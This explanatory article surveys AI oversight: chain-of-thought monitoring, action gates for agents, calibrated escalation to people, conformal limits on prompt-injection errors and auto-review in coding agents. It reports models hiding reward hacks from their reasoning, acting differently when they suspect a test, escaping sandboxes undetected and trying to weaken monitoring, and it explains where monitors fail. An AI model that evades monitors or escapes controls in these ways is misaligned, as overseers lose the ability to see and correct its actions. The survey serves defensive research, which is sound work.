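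The second reason depends on how a transformer, the network design behind nearly all leading models, works. Each time the model computes a token, information passes upward through a fixed number of layers. A result from a high layer can get back to the lowest one only if the model writes it as text and reads it back. A calculation with too many consecutive steps for one pass therefore has to go through the chain of thought, which serves as working memory. Korbak and colleagues add that people can usually understand this text, because models learn in training to use words much as people do.

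Models have also stated their intentions in their reasoning when the task did not obviously require it. Korbak and colleagues cite examples such as "Let's hack" and "I'm transferring money because the website instructed me to".

The argument implies only that some of the reasoning for a hard task appears in the text, so the part that would worry a reader could still be missing. It is also unclear whether the most serious harms require difficult reasoning. Korbak and colleagues think many do, especially those that involve long planning, but they expect exceptions as people trust agents with more important tasks.

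A refund is probably one of the exceptions, so a monitor that reads the refund agent's reasoning relies on habit, which the hint tests showed to be unreliable. The shop therefore learns much less when the monitor finds no threat in the reasoning than when it finds one.

### Scoring a monitor

*Monitoring Monitorability* (2025), an OpenAI study, scores a monitor by multiplying two rates:

g-mean² = (share of unwanted cases flagged) × (share of acceptable cases passed)

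A monitor that gets 90% of each kind right scores 0.81. One that flags everything scores 0, and one that tosses a coin scores 0.25.

As with a verifier, even a monitor with a good score will raise mostly false alarms if unwanted actions are rare. Korbak and colleagues point out that such a monitor can still be useful where a false alarm does little harm, for example if the agent can try again.

*Monitoring Monitorability* used three kinds of test. The first changed the agent's situation and checked whether the reasoning explained the change in behaviour. In the second, the monitor was asked how the agent reached its result, and in the third, whether the result had a certain property. Monitors that read the reasoning did better than monitors that saw only actions, and longer reasoning was usually easier to monitor. The paper describes the leading models of 2025 as "generally—but not perfectly—monitorable".

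METR's *Early work on monitorability evaluations* (2026) used a more direct test, in which an agent completes a side task and a monitor tries to detect it. It reports the percentage of these runs that the monitor misses with and without access to the agent's reasoning.

Harder tasks aren't always easier to monitor. *Monitorability as a Free Gift* (2026) studied reinforcement learning with automatically checked answers and found that harder test tasks were consistently less monitorable. A hard task may force a model to write more, which should help a monitor, but the text may also be harder to follow or less closely tied to the answer. A model's need to write out its reasoning is a reason to expect useful information there, but a monitor still has to extract it.

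### What models can do without writing

Korbak and colleagues' argument weakens as models become able to do more without written reasoning. *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (Pachocki and colleagues, 2026) reports OpenAI's study of this ability and of models' ability to control what they write. The study treats both as proxies for monitorability, since a model that needs to write less, or can control what it writes, could be harder to monitor.

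They found that models reasoned better without writing when the base model, the model before any further training, had lower perplexity. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text. For N tokens, to which the model gave probabilities p₁ to p_N, it is

exp(−(1/N) × Σ ln pᵢ)

A model that gives every correct token a probability of one in eight has a perplexity of 8, and better predictions lower that number. *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability* (draganover, 2026) collects evidence that models with lower perplexity have less need for written reasoning, and calls on all leading developers to publish their figures. The first stage of training is designed to lower perplexity, so if the relationship is causal, ordinary progress makes written reasoning less necessary. The correlation alone doesn't establish causation, because developers also change other things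 between models.

UK AISI measured the same ability with math problems that models had to solve without written working. According to 凤凰网科技's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on the findings, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes, while the hardest that earlier models could solve this way would take about six. These times are estimates of difficulty, and a math problem differs from a long task with tools, where every tool result is recorded as text. Still, the range of problems for which models needed written working had shrunk considerably.

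Some changes in architecture also improved unwritten reasoning in the OpenAI study. Korbak and colleagues had warned about this in 2025, because their argument assumes a fixed number of layers. A network with recurrent depth runs its activations through the same layers several times before it writes a token, so it can compute more consecutive steps without writing them down.

GPT-6 Astra uses recurrent depth, but OpenAI attributed its lower monitorability to general gains in capability. *Astra is hard to monitor* objects that OpenAI did not consider a change in the training text, which may now include many descriptions of how laboratories monitor reasoning. The cause matters because developers could choose a different architecture or filter the text, but they are unlikely to give up capability. Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, co-wrote the 2025 paper with Korbak. *Astra appears to think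 without showing its work* (Constantin, 2026) reports that he has warned against a race into unmonitorability.

### How far models control what they write

In March 2026, the evidence on the other proxy was encouraging. OpenAI's *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that’s good* describes a test of 13 reasoning models on more than 13,000 tasks. Each task paired a problem in science, general knowledge, tool use or programming with an instruction about the reasoning, such as to write it only in lowercase letters. The leading models followed the instruction in 0.1% to 15.4% of their traces, depending on the model.

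The models often wrote in their reasoning that they were breaking the instruction, but kept breaking it. Larger models had somewhat more control over their reasoning, but control fell when models reasoned for longer. Telling the models that someone was monitoring them raised their scores only slightly. OpenAI concluded that this kind of control was unlikely to be a major risk at the time, but said it didn't know why control was low or whether it would stay low. It also said that following style instructions is only a proxy for what a model with a harmful goal might do.

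Some models of that period had more control. Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, notes that Gemini 3.1 Pro had more than any current model, but nobody noticed because the test did not exist when Google released the model. GPT-6 Astra, released in September, had much more control than its predecessor.

The effect of reinforcement learning is less clear. In the March study, training on math reduced the control of a small open model, OLMo-3-7B, more than tenfold. In November, Pachocki and colleagues found that reinforcement learning can increase control, as can training on text written by other models. The findings may be compatible, since the OLMo result comes from one small model trained on math, but it is no longer a good reason to expect training to solve the problem.

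UK AISI's newer tests are consistent with part of the March finding. 凤凰网科技 reports that recent models are better than older ones at leaving specified content out of their reasoning when told to, but have difficulty keeping it out over tens of thousands of words. The tests used explicit instructions, so they don't show how often models leave content out in ordinary use.

### Signs of weakening in late 2026

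In May 2026, *Loss of Oversight* (Taylor, Heitmann and colleagues) drew partly on 25 interviews with experts to forecast that AI systems would become harder to oversee. By December, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026) had reported that many properties that make systems monitorable were weakening in UK AISI's tests, some faster than the institute had expected.

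One experiment tested monitors that see only actions by having models try to escape a sandbox, an isolated environment that limits what an agent can reach. In the least protected sandbox, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 escaped without an alert in 45% of the attempts it carried out, compared with less than 15% for earlier models and 32% for the newest model tested, code-named DERWENT.

The 45% excludes the 64% of runs in which Mythos refused to try, so about 16% of all its runs ended in an undetected escape. The Mythos tested was also a pre-release version with its safeguards switched off. The monitor caught nearly all the escapes that required the most complicated actions. It never saw the reasoning, so the experiment didn't test how well reading it would have worked. But the result shows that a developer can't simply fall back on watching actions if the reasoning becomes less informative.

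Models may also behave differently when they suspect a test. In 96% of runs in one pre-release evaluation, Mythos considered whether it was being tested. Google's Gemini 4 Argon wrote that the evaluators were reading its chain of thought. OpenAI found that its agents wrote noticeably less reasoning when told that a monitor was watching. A monitor may therefore perform differently in ordinary use than in a test that the model recognizes.

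Reading the reasoning still works in some serious cases. OpenAI reported that its agents sometimes tried to alter their own records or weaken the monitoring of internal work, but that their reasoning was transparent when they did. METR found no evidence that any agent had successfully tampered with the reasoning. UK AISI also considers monitoring useful, especially for behaviour that is hard to conceal or needs long reasoning, but it sees no sign that the trend will reverse by itself.

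Outsiders have trouble following the trend because developers publish different measurements. *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* proposes four indicators: how natural the reasoning is, how faithful it is, how much a monitor detects, and how much the reasoning adds to detection. It also found that none of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind disclosed all four.

### When training rewards the reasoning itself

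Developers can make reasoning less informative by rewarding how it looks. Google's safety card for Gemini 4 Argon, as quoted by Cheng, describes a small experimental training run in which the reward depended partly on the reasoning. Reward hacks are solutions that earn the reward in an unintended way. The share of them that the reasoning didn't mention rose from 11.2% at the start of the run to 36.4% at the end. Signs of hacking in the solutions rose by 26%, while words associated with hacking became 61% less frequent in the reasoning.

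Mentions of hacking stayed about the same in a comparable run where the reward didn't depend on the reasoning, which is good evidence that rewarding the text caused the change. A monitor that counted these mentions would have shown an improvement while the behaviour got worse.

Smaller amounts of this pressure may do little harm. OpenAI found that it had accidentally graded the reasoning of several models during training, including GPT-5.4 mini. It saw no clear fall in monitorability, though it couldn't rule out effects that are harder to measure. In *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”*, a reviewer for the safety group Redwood Research wrote that the evidence removed 80% of the concern the incident would otherwise have added.

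Leaving the reasoning out of the reward doesn't fully solve the problem either. *Output Supervision Can Obfuscate the Chain of Thought* shows that training a model to produce safe-looking answers can make its reasoning look safe too, because the same network writes both. The paper proposes two training changes that improved both monitorability and task performance over the usual method. Rewarding reasoning can also be harmless or even helpful if the rewarded text leads the model to the right result. *Predicting when RL training breaks chain of thought* used this idea to predict, with some success, which combinations of rewards would damage monitorability in two small test environments.

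### Training for informative reasoning

A developer could instead reward reasoning for how much it reveals about the action. Anwar, Bakker and colleagues, in *Analyzing and Improving Chain-of-Thought Monitorability Through Information Theory*, start by asking how much the reasoning can help a monitor at all. Let X be the customer's request, Z the agent's reasoning, O its action, and Y the property that the monitor looks for, such as whether a payment breaks the 30-day rule. The uplift δ is the accuracy of the best possible monitor that reads X and Z, minus that of the best one that reads only X. They prove that

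0 ≤ δ ≤ √(2 × I(Y; Z | X))

The term I(Y; Z | X) is the conditional mutual information, which measures how much the reasoning reduces uncertainty about Y for someone who already knows the request. If it is zero, reading the reasoning can't help, and if it is 0.02, reading it can raise accuracy by at most 20 percentage points.

Training directly on that quantity would require labels showing which payments broke the rule. Anwar and colleagues therefore train for information about the action itself, which splits into two parts:

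I(O; Z | X) = I(Y; Z | X) + I(O; Z | Y, X)

The second part is information about the action that has no bearing on Y. For instance, the agent's reasoning might show whether its reply will be long or short, but not whether the payment breaks the rule. Informative reasoning is therefore necessary but not sufficient for a useful monitor. The reasoning doesn't have to be faithful, because even reasoning that only justifies a choice the model has already made can help a monitor predict the action.

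A real monitor will do worse than the best possible one for two reasons. It may misunderstand what the reasoning implies about the action, or it may predict the action correctly but misjudge whether it is acceptable. Anwar and colleagues expect the second error to be more common with current models. For example, a monitor that correctly predicts a refund would still approve it if the monitor had the wrong refund rule.

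To compute the reward, they have the model write 16 chains of thought for the same prompt. They then compare the probability of an action given its own reasoning with the average probability over all 16:

Î = ln P(o | z, x) − ln [average of P(o | zₖ, x)]

If a refusal has a probability of 0.9 after the reasoning that led to it and 0.45 on average across chains, Î is ln(0.9/0.45), or about 0.69. If the refusal is equally likely after every chain, Î is zero, because reading a chain doesn't help predict whether the model will refuse. The method needs no labels or monitor, so it doesn't train the model to satisfy a particular monitor.

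Bakker and Anwar (2026), in *Monitorability Is Trainable*, report that another round of training with this reward improved monitorability in three models whose reasoning had become less informative in different ways. In models without this problem, the training helped monitors predict unsafe responses and made the final answer depend more on the reasoning. The results are promising, but they come from research models, and it's unclear how much the reward would help in a model like GPT-6 Astra, which can do a lot without writing out its reasoning.

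More informative reasoning isn't necessarily more accurate. Anwar and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model on hard math problems, using a deliberately flawed setup that gave the full reward to any negative answer. On a problem about melting snowballs, the model trained without the new reward reached 1/2 in its reasoning but answered −50. The monitor read only the reasoning and classified the solution as genuine. The model trained with the new reward answered 1/2, as its reasoning implied, and the monitor correctly classified the attempt as genuine, even though the answer should have been 1/5.

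## Checking an action before it runs

A monitor that reads only the agent's reasoning can approve an action that doesn't match that reasoning. The shop can avoid this by checking the action itself, and the simplest checks ignore the reasoning. For example, before the refund tool runs, ordinary code can confirm that the order exists and that the refund is no more than the customer paid. Such a check is one kind of gate, a rule that lets an action run, blocks it, or sends it for further checking.

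### Commands that cannot work

Althoubi (2026), in *Look Before You Leap*, tested a gate for shell commands, the typed instructions that many coding agents use to operate a computer. It checks three things:

1. Does the command follow the shell's grammar?
2. Is the program it names installed?
3. Does the program's help text list every option the command uses?

The test set had 9,930 commands for 482 programs. A fifth were valid, and each of the rest had one of four planted errors: broken syntax, a program that doesn't exist, an invalid long option, or an invalid short option. The three checks together caught 95.8% of the invalid commands and wrongly flagged 10.0% of the valid ones. The first two alone caught half of the invalid commands and raised no false alarms. They caught exactly half because the test was designed so that half of the planted errors were of the two kinds they detect perfectly.

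All 198 false alarms involved real options that the gate had failed to find in the help text. Althoubi therefore suggests that the first two checks should block a command, while the third should only warn. The gate typically takes under three milliseconds and needs no language model. It is less clear how many real mistakes it would catch, because Althoubi tried only 42 commands written by a Claude model, and all of them were valid.

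### Edits in the wrong place

An invalid command often produces an error message, which gives the agent a chance to recover that it doesn't get from a silent failure. To measure silent failures, Althoubi prepared 640 edits to 224 Python files and specified the correct result of each edit in advance. He wrote the edits in several formats and, before applying them, changed the files slightly, as might happen if a colleague saved a change after the agent had read the file.

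When files had shifted by one line, edits addressed by line number silently corrupted 99.1% of them. An instruction to replace lines 40 to 52, for example, overwrote the wrong lines while the software reported success. Edits that quoted the exact text to replace never failed silently, because the software rejected them when it couldn't find that text, but only 17.6% succeeded after the files had changed. Accepting similar text raised the success rate to 97.7% and put the other 2.3% of edits in the wrong place. For edits with more than one part, that error rate rose to 39.3%.

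Althoubi's own method, Robust-Apply, accepts a loose match only when there is little doubt about it:

1. Refuse the edit if the quoted text is too short to identify a place.
2. Look for an exact match, then for one that differs only in spacing. Apply the edit if there is a single match.
3. Otherwise, find the two most similar passages. Apply the edit to the better one if its similarity is at least 0.90 and exceeds the other's by at least 0.20.
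4. Otherwise, refuse and tell the agent why.

In 8,320 trials, Robust-Apply put one edit in the wrong place. It applied only 51% of single-part edits to changed files, compared with 98% for loose matching, but when it refuses an edit, the agent only has to try again.

The refund tool could have the same weakness as line numbers. If the agent tells it to refund the second order on a customer's list, and a new order shifts the list before the tool runs, the tool refunds the wrong one. If the call instead gives the order number, the item and the price, code can confirm that all three match before issuing the refund.

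### Well-formed actions can still be wrong

These checks test whether an action is well formed, not whether it should be taken. A command that deletes the wrong folder can have perfect syntax, and a refund can have a real order number and the right price even when the customer isn't entitled to it. Althoubi leaves catching such errors to tests, reviewers and other models.

Fixed permission settings can apparently enforce only a small share of the security rules that developers give coding agents. *When "Do Not" Is Not Deny* (2026) examined such rules in developers' written instructions. A classifier estimated that the agent's built-in settings could enforce 16.6% of them, and human labels suggest that the true share is lower. A setting can block a particular command or file, but it can't enforce "never commit secrets", because that depends on what the file contains.

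### A verifier at each level

A mistake can also lie in the plan rather than in any single action. *VReAct* (Afoud and Wu, 2026) proposes checking an agent's work at three levels. One verifier compares the result of each step with what the step was meant to find. Another checks whether the results fit together as the plan requires, and a third compares the final answer with the original request. At each level, ordinary code runs first, and a language model judges only what code can't check. The agent can't overrule a rejection. When it runs out of retries, it declines to answer and reports which level failed.

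The evidence so far is a small pilot with Llama 3.1 8B, using five questions that each required four linked facts. A plain ReAct agent never answered and kept searching until it reached a limit on steps or tokens. Over two passes through the questions, a version with checks answered eight of ten attempts correctly and abstained on the other two. The second pass repeated the first exactly, so this amounts to four questions out of five. The checked version also refused to repeat an identical tool call, and Afoud and Wu acknowledge that this alone might have prevented the endless searching.

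The middle verifier has not been built yet, but one failure suggests why it might be useful. The question was about a navigator who explored the east coast of the continent where Ignacio Esparza was born. The agent correctly found his birthplace in Mexico. It then looked for a navigator associated with that region, found the wrong man, and searched for whoever had explored that man's east coast. Each result passed its own check. Code that compared the type of each result with the type the next step needed would have detected the error, because the last search needed a region and received a person.

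In *Beyond Fluency*, Sinha, Das and colleagues (2026) likewise call for gates on an agent's plans, reasoning and actions, including a simulated run of each tool call before the real one. *Beyond Fluency* is a position paper without experiments.

### Updating the chance that the agent is right

A pass-or-fail check suits a question such as whether an order exists, but the evidence for a medical diagnosis builds up over several steps, and some of it may conflict. *Guideline-Grounded Evidence Accumulation for High-Stakes Agent Verification* (Zhang, Seedat and colleagues, 2026) presents GLEAN, which uses all of an agent's steps to estimate the probability that its diagnosis is correct.

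The method starts from Bayes' rule. If p is the probability of a correct answer before a step and p′ the probability after it, then

ln(p′ / (1 − p′)) = ln(p / (1 − p)) + ln(P(step | correct) / P(step | wrong))

The last term is the evidence from the step. Suppose a diagnosis is 80% likely to be right, or odds of 4 to 1. A blood test result three times as likely if the diagnosis is right as if it is wrong raises the odds to 12 to 1, or 92%. If a scan then gives a result five times as likely if the diagnosis is wrong, the odds fall to 2.4 to 1, or 71%.

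Nobody knows these likelihoods for a real agent's steps, so GLEAN uses clinical guidelines to approximate the evidence:

1. Retrieve guidelines for the diagnosis the agent reached.
2. Ask a judging model whether each step follows them, and record the probability s that it gives to "yes".
3. Convert the scores to log-odds, ln(s / (1 − s)), and add them up, halving the weight for each step further back.
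4. Convert the total into a probability, using a formula fitted to 100 runs whose diagnoses are known to be right or wrong.
5. If the result is too uncertain, consult another guideline and check whether the steps fit a competing diagnosis equally well.

Zhang and colleagues tested GLEAN on three abdominal diseases with two Qwen models. With the extra checks for uncertain cases, its AUROC ranged from 0.91 to 0.99, compared with 0.76 to 0.91 for agreement among 16 repeated runs. The guidelines contributed much of this performance. In a simpler version with the smaller model, replacing their text with an empty placeholder lowered the AUROC from 0.86 to 0.63. Fitting the formula in the fourth step hardly changed the AUROC, but it cut the average gap between stated probability and actual accuracy from 22 percentage points to 4.

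Three clinicians who reviewed 50 runs rated the tool 4.67 out of 5 for usefulness. The probabilities might be less accurate in a hospital, because the researchers chose the test runs so that half of the diagnoses were wrong. If an agent were right more often in practice, GLEAN would probably understate the agent's accuracy until someone refitted the formula. Zhang and colleagues also point out that guidelines can be out of date.

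### When to ask a person

Once a gate has a probability of error, it still needs a threshold. Let p be the chance that an action is wrong, L the loss if a wrong action runs, and a the cost of asking a person. Running the action without asking loses pL on average. Asking costs a, if the person always catches the error. The gate should therefore ask when pL > a, or equivalently when

p > a / L

Suppose a mistaken refund costs the shop £200 and a manager's review of a refund costs £4. The agent should ask the manager whenever the chance of error is above 4/200, or 2%.

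Poor calibration makes this rule expensive. If the agent reports a 1% chance of error when the true figure is 5%, it never asks, and the shop loses an average of £10 per refund when asking would have cost £4. If it reports 5% when the true figure is 1%, the shop spends £4 each time to avoid an average loss of £2. The score has to be an accurate probability, not just a ranking of risky refunds above safe ones, because the agent compares it with 2%.

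The threshold also depends on whether the shop can undo the action. If it could reverse a mistaken payment for £10 in staff time, the loss would fall to £10 and the threshold would rise to 40%. But the shop can only reverse the payment if someone notices the mistake, and otherwise the loss is still £200.

When a mistake can't be undone, the threshold can become too low to use. If deleting the wrong customer database would cost £20,000, the agent should ask whenever the chance of error is above 0.02%, or one in 5,000. The shop would need many thousands of past cases to check whether the agent's estimates were accurate at that level. Requiring approval for every deletion would be simpler.

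### Checking a remembered fact

Sometimes an agent can look a fact up again instead of asking a person. *When Is a Memory Safe Enough to Act On?* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an agent that saved a customer's address 60 days ago. The agent might send printed documents to that address without checking it, but should confirm it before sending something valuable. The memory is equally reliable in both cases, so the agent can't decide whether to check it based on reliability alone.

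Their gate, AMV-Guard, checks a fact only if the answer could change what the agent does and is worth the cost of checking. Suppose there is a 10% chance that the saved address is wrong. Not sending the parcel costs £5. A check costs 50p and is right 90% of the time. The table shows the average cost of each option for three parcels.

| Loss if the parcel goes astray | Send without checking | Check first | Decline | Cheapest option |
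|---|---|---|---|---|
| £4 | £0.40 | £0.90 | £5 | Send |
| £200 | £20 | £3.40 | £5 | Check |
| £500 | £50 | £5.50 | £5 | Decline |

The result of the check affects the decision only for the £200 parcel. For the £4 parcel, the check is a waste of money. Even if it indicated that the address was wrong, the chance of an error would be 50%, and an average loss of £2 is better than paying £5 to decline. For the £500 parcel, the check isn't reliable enough. If it confirmed the address, a 1.2% chance of error would remain, and the average loss of about £6 would exceed the £5 cost of declining, so the agent should decline without checking.

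AMV-Guard applies the same reasoning to actions that depend on several facts:

1. List the remembered facts that the proposed action relies on.
2. Estimate the chance that each one is wrong.
3. Calculate how much each available check would save on average, after its cost.
4. Run the check with the largest saving, update the estimates, and repeat.
5. When no single check is worthwhile, see whether starting a pair of checks would be. If not, act or decline.

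Wang and colleagues tested the gate in ToolSandbox, a simulated environment for tasks such as sending messages, after deliberately making many of the remembered facts out of date. An agent based on Qwen3.5-35B would have caused harm in 66.7% of the cases they evaluated if it had always acted. AMV-Guard let no harmful action through on this measure and blocked none of the safe ones. It used 33.9% fewer resources on checks than a non-adaptive version that did equally well. Wang and colleagues also varied the size of the possible loss while keeping the action and the memory the same. The gate checked 0% of low-loss cases, 15.8% of medium-loss cases and 62.8% of high-loss cases.

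The gate can't fix a bad plan, and 7.0% of all runs still ended in harm when actions based on a misunderstanding of the task are included. A simplified version of the gate also did less well in AppWorld, a simulated set of everyday apps. Compared with always acting, it reduced harmful actions from 19.0% to 7.9% of the cases evaluated, but the share of tasks completed fell from 35.5% to 28.0%.

### Limits on the average error rate

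The cost threshold and AMV-Guard both need accurate probabilities. Conformal risk control can limit how often errors get through even if the risk scores are poorly calibrated. *CORA* (Feng, Du and colleagues, 2026) uses it to check each tap or swipe that a phone agent proposes. One model gives the action a risk score, and the action runs if its score is at or below a threshold τ. A second model examines actions that score above τ and recommends asking the user, having the agent reconsider, or stopping.

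To set τ, the method uses n past actions that people have labelled harmful or harmless. It chooses the highest τ for which

(k + 1) / (n + 1) ≤ α

where k is the number of harmful actions that would have run at that threshold and α is the error rate the user will accept. If the shop has 199 labelled refunds and accepts 2%, then (k + 1)/200 can be at most 0.02, so the threshold can let through no more than three of the bad refunds. With fewer than 49 labelled refunds, no threshold meets the condition, because 1/(n + 1) is already above 2%.

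The guarantee is that the next proposed action has, on average, at most a 2% chance of being both harmful and allowed. It does not limit the share of allowed actions that are harmful, although Feng and colleagues describe it that way at one point. If the gate allows 100 of 1,000 proposed refunds and 20 of those 100 are mistakes, the shop is within its 2% limit, even though one in five of the refunds it paid was a mistake. *Uncertainty-Aware Abstention in Large Language Models with Provable Alignment Guarantees* (2026) instead aims to control the error rate among accepted answers.

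The guarantee also assumes exchangeability, which roughly means that new actions resemble the labelled ones. A holiday rush or a new kind of fraud would break this assumption. CORA tries to compensate by giving more weight to past actions from the apps the agent now uses most. Without such a correction, the limit can rise by as much as the total variation distance between the old and new cases. This distance is the largest difference between the two in the probability of any event. If it is 0.05, a 2% limit can become 7%.

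Even when the guarantee holds, the average error rate can be low while errors are common in the arguments that matter most. *Beyond Aggregate Risk* (Rahman, Rahman et al., 2026) studies prompt injection, in which an attacker plants instructions in a web page or email that the agent will read. Such text may reasonably influence the wording of a reply, but it should never change the account that receives a payment. Recipients, accounts and similar targets made up about 12% of the arguments in the paper's data, so a 1% limit on errors across all arguments would allow errors in up to about 8% of the targets (0.01/0.12 ≈ 0.08). In one test with a 10% limit, the gate allowed altered values in only 2.9% of all arguments, but it let through every target that an attacker had altered.

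Rahman and colleagues therefore set a separate limit for each type of argument. A 1% limit requires at least 99 labelled examples of that type, but no calibration set contained more than 22 examples of passwords and other credentials. They had to pool credentials with other risky types, so the guarantee covers the group but not credentials alone.

In recorded runs from six models, including GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro, attacks succeeded 39.7% of the time without a defence and never succeeded with the separate limits. But the limits also reduced the share of tasks completed, from 35.1% to 9.9% when the gate rejected flagged calls and to 25.2% when it replaced suspicious values with trusted ones. The agents might have done better in live runs, where they could have tried another approach after a rejection.

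### People who approve too easily

The simplest check is to have a person approve every risky action. Metere (2026), in *Skills as Verifiable Artifacts*, argues that this doesn't work for long, because busy people start approving everything. He proposes that software classify each action as reversible or irreversible, and ask a person to approve the irreversible ones unless the agent's instructions had already been verified separately. This is a design proposal, but there is now good evidence that people do start approving everything.

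Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes a study in which a research vendor had 1,053 paid testers work with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. Partway through each session, one approval request was for a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6% of the testers refused it. The refusal rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more requests. An automated classifier blocked 89% of the same commands, and its rate didn't fall over time.

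The testers were not working on their own projects, so they may have been less careful than usual. Ordinary users approve 97% of permission requests, but most requests are probably safe, so this doesn't prove users are careless. But they reject 39% of the plans Claude presents, so they may pay more attention when a request is less routine.

A reviewer who misses errors also changes the cost threshold. If a person catches a share d of the errors, asking prevents an average loss of only dpL, and the threshold becomes

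p > a / (dL)

If the shop's manager caught only 13.6% of bad refunds, the chance of error would have to be above about 15%, instead of 2%, for asking her to be worth £4. If she caught 5%, it would have to be above 40%. Sending her fewer cases might make her more attentive to each one, which is a reason to use cheaper checks for routine refunds.

### Gates in deployed coding agents

Developers of coding agents have begun to replace most human approvals with review by a second model. By November 2026, interactive Claude Code sessions started in auto mode on every plan, according to *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026). OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, has a similar feature called Auto-review, but the user still reviews requests by default. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* and OpenAI's *Auto-review* describe how the two features work.

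| | Claude Code auto mode | Codex Auto-review |
|---|---|---|
| Runs without model review | Reading and searching files, edits inside the project | Anything the sandbox permits |
| What the reviewing model sees | User messages and tool calls | User messages, the agent's visible updates, tool calls and their results |
| Hidden reasoning | Not included | Not included |
| Stops the agent after | 3 denials in a row or 20 in a session | 3 denials in a row or 10 in the last 50 reviews |

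Neither gate reads the agent's private reasoning. Anthropic also removes everything the agent writes to the user, so that these messages can't sway the reviewer toward a bad decision. When Anthropic tried including the agent's messages and the tool results, the reviewer was worse at catching actions the user hadn't authorized. Without them, though, the reviewer can't tell whether an agent that cancels a job by its ID looked up the ID or invented it. A refund gate of this kind would need separate code to confirm the order number.

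Claude Code's reviewer works in two stages. A quick first pass flags anything doubtful, and the model then reasons about only the flagged actions. On 10,000 real tool calls by Anthropic staff, the first pass alone would have blocked 8.5% of harmless actions, and the full process blocked 0.4%. But the full process missed 17% of 52 real actions that had gone too far, compared with 6.6% for the first pass alone. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the reviewer identified the action as dangerous but wrongly classed it as approved by the user. For instance, a request to "clean up" a proposed code change doesn't give permission to overwrite the project's history.

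Codex relies more on its sandbox, which restricts the files it can change. Network access is also off by default, according to OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security*. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen et al., 2026) illustrates the effect with 10,000 actions inside OpenAI. The sandbox permitted 9,280 of them. Without the reviewer, each of the other 720 would have interrupted the user, but the reviewer approved 713. After the seven denials, the agent found a safer way to continue in four cases and asked the user in three.

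In tests with artificial cases, the reviewer denied 90.3% of actions that went beyond the user's request. But people and AI systems trying to defeat it found ways to mislead it, and it doesn't review what an agent does inside the sandbox. Both companies warn against relying on these checks alone. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems.

Leaving out the reasoning keeps the agent from using it to persuade the gate, but it also hides some useful evidence. If an agent approved a refund because the customer threatened to leave a bad review, a gate that sees only the request and the call would probably allow it, but a monitor that reads the reasoning could stop it. Anthropic and OpenAI both recommend using such monitoring alongside their gates.
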